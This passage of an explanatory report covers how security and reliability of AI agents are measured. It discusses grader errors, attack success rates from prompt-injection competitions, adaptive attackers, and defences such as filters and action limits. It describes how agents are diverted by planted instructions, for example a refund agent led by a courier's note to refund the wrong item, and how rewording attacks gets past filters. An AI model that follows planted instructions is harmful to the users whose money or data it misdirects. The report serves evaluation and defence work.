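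Participants could appeal when the automatic graders rejected an attack, first to a stronger model and then to a person at the UK AI Security Institute. Nobody had a reason to appeal a success, so the appeals corrected only wrong rejections. Wrong successes matter most when nearly all attacks fail. The competition had about 1.74 million failed attempts and 62,000 successes. If the graders had wrongly passed one attempt for every 100 that failed, about 17,000 of the successes, more than a quarter, would be false.

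### How often a language model marks wrongly

*ShellBench* checked its grader against human judgments. For 90 of its 100 tasks, the grader is GPT-6.1 Sol, which opens the files the agent left and marks a list of yes/no criteria, some about correctness and some about safety. People marked a sample of the same decisions without seeing the model's verdicts, and agreed with it on 250 of 278, or 89.9%.

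The grader's passes were more trustworthy than its fails. People confirmed 186 of its 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 fails. On safety criteria, they confirmed 81 of 84 passes and 10 of 17 fails.

Across all runs, the grader passed 94% of safety criteria and failed 6%. If the sample is typical, the real failures it caught make up 0.06 × 10/17 = 3.5% of all safety decisions, and those it missed make up 0.94 × 3/84 = 3.4%. The true failure rate would be 6.9%, close to the measured 6%, even though the grader caught only about half of the real failures. This estimate is rough because it depends on three missed failures in the sample, but it shows that an overall rate can be nearly right when many individual marks are wrong.

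Errors on single criteria also add up, because a task passes only if every criterion does. If a grader wrongly failed 2% of the criteria that an agent had met, it would fail faultless work on an eight-criterion task 1 − 0.98⁸ = 15% of the time. The people in the ShellBench check marked only single criteria, so the accuracy of ShellBench's whole-task marks is unknown. Those marks also vary. When the researchers regraded 40 unchanged submissions, six got both a pass and a fail.

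### Strict rules and wrong answer keys

A grader can apply its rules correctly and still give a misleading result. In ShellBench's restaurant task, the user asks for one place to eat and for the files that settled the budget and timing. Of 531 runs, 522 chose the right restaurant, but only 152 passed. Another 331 failed only because they didn't name every required file, and they got the same mark as a run that recommended a closed restaurant. The rule is not arbitrary, since the user asked for the files, but the 28.6% pass rate greatly understates how often runs chose the right restaurant.

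Such a rule can also change the ranking of harnesses. Naming files was the only thing GPT-6.1 Sol failed on in eight of nine runs in the Codex harness, but in one of nine in OpenClaw. When the researchers removed the criteria about naming sources and out-of-date information from the whole benchmark, Codex moved from fourth to first of the five harnesses.

Marking rules that are too narrow pass runs that should fail. Of the 26,151 ShellBench runs that met every correctness criterion, 2,589 (9.9%) failed a safety criterion, and a test that checked only correctness would have passed them all. In one task, a private calendar entry helps the agent choose a clinic appointment, but the agent must not mention the entry in its reply.

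The answer key may also be wrong. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. The faults Princeton lists include incorrect answers, ambiguous descriptions, contradictions with the airline's policy, and past dates that made the requested action impossible.

Rabanser and colleagues compared agents on all 50 tasks and on the 26 sound ones. Without the faulty tasks, accuracy rose substantially for all agents. The agents' confidence ratings also matched their results better, because an agent that solves a task and says so looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. Safety scores improved for almost every agent, but consistency and robustness did not reliably improve.

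The formula for outcome consistency may explain part of this, because it gives a perfect score to a task the agent fails on every run. In an extreme case, if an agent passed 80% of runs on each of the 26 sound tasks and none on the 24 faulty ones, each sound task would score 0.36 for consistency and each faulty task would score 1.

| Tasks included | Accuracy | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|
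| All 50 | 41.6% | 0.67 |
| The 26 sound tasks | 80% | 0.36 |

Removing the faulty tasks nearly doubles this agent's accuracy and almost halves its consistency, though its behaviour is the same.

Faulty tasks also lower pass^k. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, found that errors and ambiguities in the airline tasks had understated the pass^5 of leading agents by nearly 50%. They argue that testers should read the record of each run, because a pass or fail mark alone can't show whether the agent or the test was at fault. Old scores on the benchmark also need caution because the 2026 version includes more than 75 corrections to tasks, according to the software vendor Future AGI.

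### Passing for the wrong reason

In an attack test, any run in which the attacker fails counts as a pass, whatever the cause. Suppose the shop runs the kettle task 100 times with the planted note in the order record, and this happens:

| What the agent did | Runs | Toaster refunded | Kettle refunded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the note, ignored it and refunded the kettle | 32 | No | Yes |
| Refunded the kettle without ever opening the note | 30 | No | Yes |
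| Refused the customer before looking up the order | 15 | No | No |
| Crashed before looking up the order | 10 | No | No |
| Followed the note but entered the wrong order number | 5 | No | No |
| Followed the note and also refunded the kettle | 8 | Yes | Yes |

The attack succeeded in 8 of 100 runs, which gives an attack success rate of 8% and an adversarial pass rate of 92%. But only 45 runs tested whether the agent would resist the note, because the agent never read the note in the other 55. Of those 45, the note diverted 13 (29%), and the attacker got the money in 8 (18%). In the other five diverted runs, the agent used the wrong order number, so it did no damage.

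An agent that rarely opens delivery notes is safer for that reason, so if it opens them as often in real use, 8% is the right estimate of how often this attack would work. To compare how well two agents resist planted text, the tester should count only the runs in which they read it. Crashes are poor protection in either case. If the shop fixed the fault behind the ten crashes and those runs went like the 45, the attack success rate would rise to about 9.8% because the agent was working better.

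Kirgis and colleagues distinguish hard refusals, in which a model declines a task outright, from soft refusals, in which it stops engaging without explanation. Tests of ability count both as failures, but tests that check only whether the attacker succeeded count both as passes.

ShellBench grades safety during ordinary tasks, and a run that leaves no files fails every criterion, including those for safety. Of the 53,100 runs, 711 left no files. Muse Wonder Full failed a safety criterion in 26.0% of its runs in Claude Code, but it left no files in 18.9% of all its runs there. Several criteria also fail an answer for leaving something out. In the 20 public tasks, submissions most often failed the criterion that requires the answer to arrange cover for a child's school pickup (422 of 531). The researchers acknowledge that such criteria partly measure whether an answer is complete.

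### Ordinary tasks, with and without an attack

An adversarial pass rate is hard to interpret without the success rate on ordinary tasks. A program that did nothing would pass every adversarial test, and weak agents such as Command R+ can also look secure. Hofer and colleagues therefore report success rates without attacks alongside attack success rates.

Testers also need the success rate on the same tasks with the attack present. Suppose the refund agent handles 90% of ordinary requests correctly but stops work whenever it notices a planted instruction. Its adversarial pass rate might be 100%, but anyone who can write a delivery note could block a customer's refund, and neither rate would show this. An attack can also disrupt the ordinary task without achieving its goal, for example when the extra text distracts the agent and it refunds the wrong amount.

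These three rates still leave out how often the agent completes the user's task without serving the attacker. In the table, the agent refunded the kettle in 70% of runs, resisted the attacker in 92%, and did both in 62%. The first two figures alone would allow any joint rate from 62% to 70%, because the attacker's successes might fall among the runs with a kettle refund or among the others. The range is much wider when the rates are lower. An agent that completes the user's task in 60% of attacked runs and resists the attacker in 60% may do both in as few as 20% or as many as 60%. Testers can remove this uncertainty by publishing the joint count, which they already have because both marks come from the same runs.

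### Attempts, scenarios and models

Suppose the shop tries five different notes on each of ten orders. Three of the 50 runs end with a toaster refund, each on a different order. The attack success rate is 6% if the shop counts attempts and 30% if it counts orders. The first figure is an attacker's success rate on a single try, and the second is the share of orders he could exploit with five tries each.

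In the Agent Red Teaming competition, held from 8 March to 6 April 2025, nearly 2,000 people attacked 22 language models acting as agents in 44 scenarios. In one scenario, the attacker talks to a medical clerk and tries to get another patient's records. In another, the attacker plants text in an event listing so that a calendar assistant deletes its user's appointments. According to the organiser, Gray Swan (2025), attacks succeeded in 62,137 of 1,797,957 chats, or 3.5%. By model, the rate ranged from 1.47% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its reasoning mode to 6.49% for Llama 3.3 70B.

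The Decoder's article *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* reported the 1.8 million attacks and 62,000 successes, but gave a very different success rate, an average of 12.7%. That figure comes from the competition paper, which gives average rates of 5.7% for direct attacks through the chat, 27.1% for instructions planted in material the agent reads, and 12.7% for all attacks. The paper doesn't state what these averages are taken over.

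The 5.7% and 27.1% rates can't be shares of all chats. If they were, and each chat was either a direct or a planted attack, the overall share of successful chats would lie between them, but it is 3.5%. The 12.7% rate isn't an average of the rates for the 22 models either, since the highest of those is 6.49% and their mean is 3.6%. The researchers may have calculated a rate for each scenario, or for each participant in each scenario, and then averaged those rates.

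An average of per-scenario success rates can be much higher than the overall rate. Suppose a hard scenario has 20 successes in 1,000 chats and an easy one has 30 in 100. Together they have 50 successes in 1,100 chats, or 4.5%, but the average of their two rates, 2% and 30%, is 16%. The 12.7% figure may therefore be a correct average, but it isn't the chance that an attempt succeeded.

The 3.5% success rate is also hard to interpret, because the prizes affected what people attempted. Five participants tied for first place with 924 unique successes each, or 21 × 44, which suggests that beating a given model in a given scenario counted only once per person. Participants would then have had little reason to repeat an attack that worked, but they could fail any number of times before finding one. The 3.5% therefore reflects how long people searched, which was about 29 chats per success. (*Current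 State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about the competition, gives one in 25.) Someone who already had a working attack would probably succeed much more often.

The researchers filtered the successful attacks with a stricter language model, kept up to five for each pairing of scenario and model (4,700 in all), and replayed them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. They then measured the share of scenarios in which at least one attack worked. With one attempt per scenario, this share was between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. With ten attempts it was close to 100% for most models, and with 100 nearly every model broke its rules in nearly every scenario.

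These rates are higher partly because the attacks had already worked on some model, and partly because a scenario counts if one attempt in ten or 100 succeeds. Repeated attempts have a large effect on their own. If every attempt had the competition's 3.5% chance of success, independently of the others, an attacker would succeed at least once in 30% of scenarios after ten attempts and in 97% after 100. The result for ten attempts counts scenarios, so most of the individual attacks could have failed, although The Decoder's caption says nearly every attack succeeded.

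| Figure | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | Successful chats | 1,797,957 chats with 22 models |
| 1.47% to 6.49% | Successful chats with one model | All chats with that model |
| 12.7% | An average of success rates | Not stated |
| 100% | Scenarios in which a model failed at least once during the competition | All scenarios, for each model |
| 20% to 60% | Scenarios in which one replayed attack worked | 44 scenarios, for each of 19 models |
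| Close to 100% for most models | Scenarios in which at least one of ten replayed attacks worked | 44 scenarios, for each of 19 models |

A later competition, described in 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, drew more than 250,000 attack attempts against 13 models. At least one attack succeeded against each model, so the attack success rate counted by model was 100%. But a model would have to be extraordinarily resistant to withstand all of the thousands of attempts made against it.

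### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare and each rate measures its quantity accurately. Their examples are jailbreaks of chat models, but the reasoning applies equally to agents.

Success rates measured with different numbers of attempts fail the first condition. In one published comparison, GCG, which edits attack text token by token, scored 31% with one response per goal. Another jailbreak method scored 89%, but it drew 392 responses per goal, eight at each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising one. If each response independently has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 succeeds 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 requests with no attack added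 to a small Llama 2 model, 50 times each at a high temperature, and at least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on that model, though with a different grader.

The requests themselves can also undermine a comparison. Those 160 requests were supposed to break companies' rules, but some were harmless, such as one asking how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Ten were about political activities, and Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of them. A model that answered the other nine might be doing nothing wrong, but the test would still count its answers as successful attacks.

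Grader errors can violate the second condition even when two tests use the same grader. If α is the true attack success rate, the expected measured rate is

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real successes that the grader recognises and FPR is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly marks as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have a true rate of 50%, with a grader that is right 80% of the time on each. One measures 46% and the other 60%. This happens if the grader recognises 76% of real successes on the first system and wrongly adds 16% of the failures, while on the second the shares are 90% and 30%.

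Graders can make different errors on different systems. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two graders often marked one type of safe response from Claude 2.1 as harmful, an error that was rare for other models. They recommend that testers measure and publish the grader's errors separately for each system and each kind of attack.

Grader errors matter even more for agents that resist most attacks. If 1% of attacks truly succeed, a grader that recognises 90% of successes (the true positive rate, TPR) and wrongly counts 3% of failures as successes (the false positive rate, FPR) would give a measured rate of 0.9% + 2.97% = 3.9%, and most of the successes it counted would be false. A tester who knows both error rates can calculate the true rate as α = (measured rate − FPR)/(TPR − FPR), but she has to know the FPR very precisely. If it were 3.5% instead of 3%, the same measured 3.9%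 would imply a true rate of about 0.4%.

Rates from the same competition are not fully comparable either. OpenAI's o3 joined the Agent Red Teaming competition late and had only 13,958 chats, compared with more than 100,000 for some models. According to the paper, the late start may have inflated o3's rate, perhaps because participants had weeks of practice by then. Replaying the same 4,700 attacks on every model removes that difference but favors the newcomers, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, because the attacks were drawn from successes against most of the other models and none against these two. Both still broke their rules in nearly every scenario within 100 attempts.

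## How the pass rate falls as the attacker tries harder

If a planted note fails to get the toaster refunded, the dishonest courier can write another. His chance of success depends on how many tries he gets. Let a be the chance that one attempt succeeds in a given case, and suppose that attempts are independent. The agent resists k attempts in a row with probability (1 − a)^k, so

share of cases broken within k attempts = 1 − average of (1 − a)^k,

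where the average covers all the cases in the test. Testers often call this figure ASR@k, for attack success rate at k attempts.

The term (1 − a)^k is pass^k, with "pass" now meaning that the agent resisted. A user needs every run to go well, but an attacker can keep retrying until one goes badly, like the programmer who can retry until something works. Resistance that holds on most runs therefore won't stop the attacker for long.

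If the erratic refund agent follows a planted note 1% of the time on every order, the attacker breaks 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63% of orders within 100 attempts per order. If the steady agent always follows the note on 1% of orders and never on the rest, the attacker breaks 1% of orders with either one attempt per order or 100. A test with one attempt per order gives both agents the same 1% failure rate.

The steady agent's advantage disappears if the attacker plants one note in each of 100 random orders, because at least one note then works 63% of the time against either agent.

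For a given average success rate, the share of cases broken is highest when every case is equally weak and lowest when a few cases always break. A single-attempt rate therefore gives only a range for what happens after more attempts. Late in 2025 the security firm Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5 with one, ten and 100 attempts, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported the results, which fall inside that range:

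| Attempts | If every case had a 4.7% chance | Measured | If 4.7% of cases always broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% | 4.7% |
| 100 | 99.2% | 63.0% | 4.7% |

Many cases were vulnerable, but more than a third withstood 100 attempts. The Decoder describes the test as a benchmark of very strong attacks, while *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) attributes the same figures to attacks that adapted to the model in programming tasks. The difference matters because the formula assumes that the tenth attempt is no better than the first, which may not hold if the attacks adapted.

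### Attackers who learn from failure

An adaptive attacker uses each failure to improve the next attempt, so the chance of success changes from one attempt to the next. The agent resists k attempts with probability (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…(1 − a_k), where a_j is the chance that attempt j succeeds given that all earlier attempts failed.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, started from instructions that attackers had planted on real web pages. They tried them on 1,024 tasks against agents built on seven models, first with the instruction exactly as they had found it. When that failed, one language model studied the run to work out why, and others rewrote the instruction, its formatting or its place on the page. Every attempt began from the same saved state, and the search stopped at the first success or after 64 attempts. The last column below is this report's formula applied to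 the first-attempt rate, on the assumption that every task is equally weak:

| Model | First attempt, unrevised | Within 64 attempts, revised | Most that 64 unrevised attempts could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 27% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% | 31% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 85% |
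| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 95.02% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93.55% | 93% |

Repetition alone could not have produced the increase in attack success against GPT-5.5, Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2, so the revisions must have made the attacks better. For Sonnet 5, extra tries might explain the whole increase. The estimates of the most that repetition could add are rough, since GPT-5.5's first-attempt rate is based on five successes.

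Revising the instructions also changed the models' safety ranking. Sonnet 5 moved from fourth to first, and Kimi K2, which had tied for second, came last. Still, attacks succeeded against all seven models on 284 tasks, about nine in ten of the tasks that Sonnet 5 failed.

Attackers' success depended on their goal. Some goals required changing only the agent's answer, such as getting a shop's agent to tell a customer the wrong return deadline. Others required changing the state of an application, such as getting the agent to issue a refund. Attackers reached 40.57% of the answer goals and 7.90% of the state goals against Sonnet 5, and 81.43% and 28.52% against GPT-5.5. Against the other five models, they reached 59% to 91% of the state goals. Most of the goals in the sample concerned answers, so the overall attack success rates overstate how often Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 would take a harmful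 action.

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) directly tested whether an attacker's ability to learn from earlier rounds matters. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played attacker and defender in every combination, five times on each of 21 scenarios, for a total of 945 contests. In one scenario, the defender decides whether to accept a scientific paper, and the attacker writes the reply to the paper's reviewers. The attacker could see how the defender had responded in earlier rounds, but the defender started each round with no memory of them.

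In the first round, attacks succeeded in 0% of contests against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1.0% against Gemini. Within fifteen rounds, the success rate had reached 7.9% against Opus, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini, and it was still rising when the contests ended. On three scenarios, the researchers also gave attackers 15 attempts either with or without access to their earlier attempts. Attackers with access won 13 of 36 contests, and those without it won none.

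Memory also helped defenders. In another comparison, attackers won 31 of 54 contests when the defender started fresh each round and 17 of 54 when it remembered earlier rounds. A shop that opens a new session for every customer loses that protection, though it could recover some by logging suspicious notes and blocking people who keep sending them. These defenders only produced text and used no tools, so the contests measured models more than whole agents.

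### Defences against fixed and adaptive attacks

Defences that developers add around a model can also look stronger than they are when the attack never changes. Ma and colleagues tested ten such defences, first with AgentDojo's important-message attack and then with attacks that a language model revised six times.

Attack success rates rose most against filters, which screen what the agent reads for planted instructions. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent's model, the rate rose from 0% to 28.0% against a filter called PIGuard and from 12.6% to 33.4% against another called DataFilter. Filters look for text that reads like an instruction, so an attacker can get past them by making the planted instruction read like ordinary data.

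Defences that limit what the agent may do held up better. A rule that the agent can refund only the order the customer named would block the toaster refund however the courier worded his note. Progent, which checks each tool call against a list of permitted actions, held the adaptive attack to a 7.7% success rate. ROPE and CaMeL track where each piece of data came from, so rewording the attack does little against them as long as their rules are right. DRIFT relies partly on a language model's judgement, and the success rate against it rose from 2.6% with fixed attacks to 6.4% with adaptive ones.

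Defences also reduce the share of ordinary tasks that agents complete. PIGuard and a similar filter cut it by a quarter to a half, DRIFT by 18 to 25 percentage points on two of the models, and Progent and ROPE by at most seven points. CaMeL cut it more than any other defence on four of the five models. A defence can also score well because the model already resists the attack. The fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so every defence added to it scored close to perfect.

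Attack success also depended on how much the user's request specified. Some requests state the action and all its details, some leave details such as the amount to a document, and some tell the agent to do whatever a document says. On GPT-4o-mini with no defence, the fixed attack succeeded on 87.5% of the last kind, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the other two. PIGuard appeared to close this gap, but it let through 54.2% of adaptive attacks on the most open requests and 17.3% on the fully specified ones. A test suite of precise requests would therefore make a filter look safer than it is for users who delegate more.

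Other tests of defences that limit actions are small but gave similar results. Narisetty and colleagues tested one such defence, Progent, on a weak open model. It cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written to get around it succeeded 2.6% of the time. They used a single hand-written template and say that a stronger search might succeed. They are cautious because of an earlier study of twelve defences, mostly ones that try to recognise or resist hostile text. Most of these were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attackers beat most of them more than 90% of the time.

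Damianakis and Psounis replayed attacks that had worked on an undefended model, trying each one once against Progent, DRIFT and ROPE. Between 2.6% and 8.3% worked again. They did not revise the attacks to get past the defences, so an adaptive attacker could succeed more often.

### Where the attack enters

A model's score depends on where the attack appears, even when the wording is the same. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) used AgentDojo to place identical text either in the data a tool returned, like the courier's delivery note, or in the description that tells the agent what the tool does, which an outside supplier might write.

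The study covered 13 models. Gemini 3 Flash followed the planted text 8.8% of the time when it came in the data and 74.6% when it came in the description. GPT-4.1 followed it 54.9% of the time in the data and 6.8% in the description. Of the 78 possible pairs of models, 35 (44.9%) changed order when the text moved. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about half of all pairs, so a model's rank in one position predicted very little about its rank in the other.

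The changes in absolute risk were less dramatic for most models. Testing only the data position understated a model's worse score by a mean of 9.1 points but a median of 1.4, because Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 account for much of the mean. The weaker position was partly predictable. When the researchers used three of AgentDojo's settings to predict it, they were right in the fourth 76.9% of the time.

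The shop should choose its tests based on who can write the text its agent reads. If the shop built all its own tools, attackers can't change the tool descriptions, so testing the delivery notes matters most. If the courier company supplies the tracking tool, the shop should test both.

Repeating the user's request after each tool result, or marking outside text as untrusted, worked well against planted data but much less well against attacks through descriptions. A filter that took the descriptions into account reduced exposure to both.

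### What developers publish

Developers report some of their own tests in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives results on the IPI (indirect prompt injection) benchmark, which replays attacks from a public competition. Schneier (2026) quotes these results in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 0.2% of cases on one attempt and 2.0% within 15, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Within 15 attempts, the figure was 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A later Anthropic *System Card* (2026), for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model yet on this benchmark.

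These attacks are fixed, so later attempts were not adjusted based on earlier ones. If each attempt had a 0.2% chance of success in every case, 3.0% of cases would break within 15 attempts, which is not far above the measured 2.0%. The weakness therefore seems to be spread over many cases, and more attempts would probably break more of them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its headline on a separate test, in which no attack on a browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios. The 2.0% on the IPI benchmark shows that attacks on the same model can still succeed by other routes.

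An earlier Anthropic system card gave results for up to 200 attempts. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 in a programming environment. When it operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance that at least one of 200 attempts would succeed was 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. A buyer who saw only the programming result would badly underestimate the risk of letting the same model use a desktop.

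OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 covers "known" attacks, which amount to a fixed suite. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI also used GPT-Red, its automated attacker, which sends an attack, observes the response and tries again (The Hacker News, 2026). TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the rules. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red, so this low rate may not hold for attackers that use other methods.

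In OpenAI's tests of instructions hidden in emails, web pages and files, the average attack success rate per attempt was 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 3.32% and 2.94% for the other two versions, Terra and Luna. If attempts are independent, Sol's rate could mean that anywhere from 3.77% to 44% of cases break within 15 tries. Sol was the least robust of the three in these tests but the most robust on the IPI benchmark.

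When Google reports results against adaptive attackers, it states how many attempts the attacker had. Damianakis and Psounis cite its safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, in which Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted an adaptive attacker with 150 attempts in 60% of scenarios. When the attacker could use only one technique, which disguises planted text as part of the conversation, the model resisted in 36%. The unrestricted attacker could also have used that technique but evidently did not use it enough. Even a test that allows many adaptive attempts therefore gives only a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve.

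### Why testers still use fixed attacks

In its card for Claude Opus 5.5, which Damianakis and Psounis quote, Anthropic warns that "fixed datasets of known attacks can provide a false sense of security". Fixed suites remain useful, partly because they need little computing. One fixed attack on AgentDojo's 949 cases takes 949 runs, while the broadest adaptive search that Damianakis and Psounis ran on them took 305,400 runs and 96 hours of GPU computing for a single open model.

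Fixed attacks also make models easier to compare. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 faced the same attacks, so the fall from 5.5% to 2.0% reflects a change in the model, apart from chance. An adaptive score also depends on the attacker. Researchers broke between 42.9% and 84.1% of AgentDojo cases on that same open model, Qwen3.6-35B, depending on which adaptive method they used under the same cap on computing. If a developer switched to a better attacker between releases, a safer model could get a worse score.

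The two approaches sometimes produce similar results. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, the fixed attack broke 4 of 97 cases and the best adaptive method broke 6. But that method generated all its attacks with one mid-sized open model, and a stronger attacker might have widened the gap.

Testers can save successful adaptive attacks and reuse them as a fixed test, but the saved attacks work best against the model they were developed on. Jain and colleagues replayed the attacks from 62 winning contests three times against each of their three models. The attacks succeeded in 67% of trials against the original model and 12% against the others. A saved suite therefore tends to make newer models look more secure than they are, as the replayed competition attacks did.

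Rerunning the adaptive search on each version avoids this. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* describes how Google DeepMind continuously runs a set of adaptive attacks against past, current and future Gemini models. Testing the old models against the new attacks helps distinguish a better attacker, which raises the success rate against every model, from a weaker new model, which raises it only against that one. The shop could do the same on a small scale by replaying its saved notes after every change to the agent and, before each major update, giving a fresh attacker the same number of attempts against the old version and the new one.

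## How many tests a reliability figure needs

A shop that replays its saved notes after every change must also decide how many runs to make before it trusts the result. Suppose its refund agent passes 90 of 100 different tasks. If the tests are independent and each passes with probability p, the pass rate over n tests has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n),

which is 3 points here. As Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains, the 95% confidence interval runs 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed rate, from 84% to 96%. Intervals built this way contain the true rate about 95% of the time. The error shrinks with the square root of n, so the shop would need 900 tests to get it down to one point.

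The formula is unreliable on small tests. For 19 passes in 20, it gives an interval of 85% to 105%, while an exact calculation gives 75% to 99.9%. For 20 passes in 20, it gives an error of zero, even though the agent could still fail. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) warns that this formula, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), typically makes intervals much too narrow on benchmarks of fewer than a few hundred items.

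### When nothing fails

If all n tests pass, the tester can still put an upper limit on the failure rate f. The 95% limit is the rate at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives f ≈ 3/n.

After 300 straight passes, a tester can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is under 1%. Claiming fewer than one failure in 10,000 takes about 30,000 straight passes. If one run fails, the 1% claim needs 473 runs instead of about 300. The true rate may be far lower than the claimed limit. No attack on Claude Opus 5's browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios, which is compatible with an attack success rate of up to 2.3% on scenarios of that kind.

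Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how far a clean record should change someone's mind, using AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, as her example. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 requests has a 59% chance of passing all 520. A clean record therefore hardly helps to tell that model from one that fails half as often, since it only reduces the odds in favour of the less safe model to 0.77 times what they were. At higher failure rates the same record is strong evidence, shifting the odds by a factor of about 14 towards a 0.5% rate over a 1% rate. Even one failure in 520 would favour 0.5%, because a model with a 1% rate would fail about five times on average.

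### Repeats are not new tasks

These calculations assume independent tests. Three runs of the kettle return are not three independent tests of how the agent handles returns, because they all share whatever makes the kettle easy or hard. For M tasks with N runs each, Milletarì and Kundu split the variance of the average pass rate into two parts:

variance = B/M + W/(M × N).

B is the between-task variance, which measures how much the true success rate p differs from task to task. W is the within-task variance, the average of p(1 − p) over the tasks. It equals half the chance that two runs of the same task disagree. Running each task more times shrinks only the term that contains W.

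GPT-6 Astra's results on ShellBench supply realistic values. Its average pass rate was 0.625, so a single run of a random case has a variance of 0.625 × 0.375 = 0.2344. Over three runs, 26.3% of cases had mixed results. Two of the three pairs of runs disagree in a mixed case, so two runs of a case disagreed 17.5% of the time. That makes W about 0.088 and leaves about 0.147 for B. On a test of 100 tasks with three runs each, an agent with these variances has a standard error of

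√(0.147/100 + 0.088/300) = 0.042, or 4.2 points.

A tester who treated all 300 runs as independent would get √(0.2344/300), or 2.8 points.

| What the tester does | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Runs 100 tasks three times each | 4.2 points |
| Runs the same 100 tasks endlessly | 3.8 points |
| Runs 300 different tasks once each | 2.8 points |
| Runs 100 tasks three times each, and claims a pass rate for those 100 tasks only | 1.7 points |

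The last row leaves out B because a claim about those 100 tasks doesn't depend on which tasks the tester picked. For the three-run test, an error of 2.8 points is therefore too small for a claim about tasks in general and too large for a claim about the tasks in the test. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* calls accuracy on tasks in general "generalized accuracy" and accuracy on the tasks in the test "benchmark accuracy", and points out that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

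The split also distinguishes the two refund agents. If the shop picks 100 requests at random, the steady agent's standard error is 3 points no matter how many times each request is run, because W is zero. For the erratic agent, B is zero, so running each request three times cuts the error from 3 points to 1.7. NIST describes a similar contrast in real tests. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two sets of reasoning questions, one made up of word problems about tables and the other asking whether arguments are logically valid. The models were more consistent on each table question than on each logic question, but they varied more between questions in the table set.

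Milletarì and Kundu show the effect of the mistake by simulating an agent on 20 tasks, each with a random chance of success between 0 and 1, and running every task 20 times. The pass rate was 48%, with a correct standard error of 7.3 points and a pooled one of 2.5. As they raised the number of runs to 100, the pooled error kept shrinking while the correct one levelled off. They advise adding runs to learn more about the tasks in the test, and adding tasks to learn about similar ones.

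They don't settle how to divide a fixed budget between tasks and repeated runs. For estimating the average pass rate alone, one run on each of as many tasks as possible is best, because the part of the formula with W depends only on the total number of runs, while the part with B shrinks as those runs are spread over more tasks. But single runs can't distinguish a steady agent from an erratic one or show how often an agent passes every time. Writing a new task and checking its answer also usually costs more than rerunning an old one.

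Miller shows that setting the temperature to zero can move variance from W into B instead of eliminating it. In his example, a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions of a true/false test. At temperature zero, a question that the model got right 60% of the time becomes one it always gets right, and a 40% question becomes one it always gets wrong. B triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeated runs no longer reduce the error.

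Testers can resample instead of using the formulas. Li and colleagues calculated the intervals for their single-run scores by repeatedly drawing 507 tasks at random, with replacement, from their set of 507 and measuring how much the score varied. They kept all 20 runs of a task together, so repeat runs did not count as new tasks.

### How much of a score is chance

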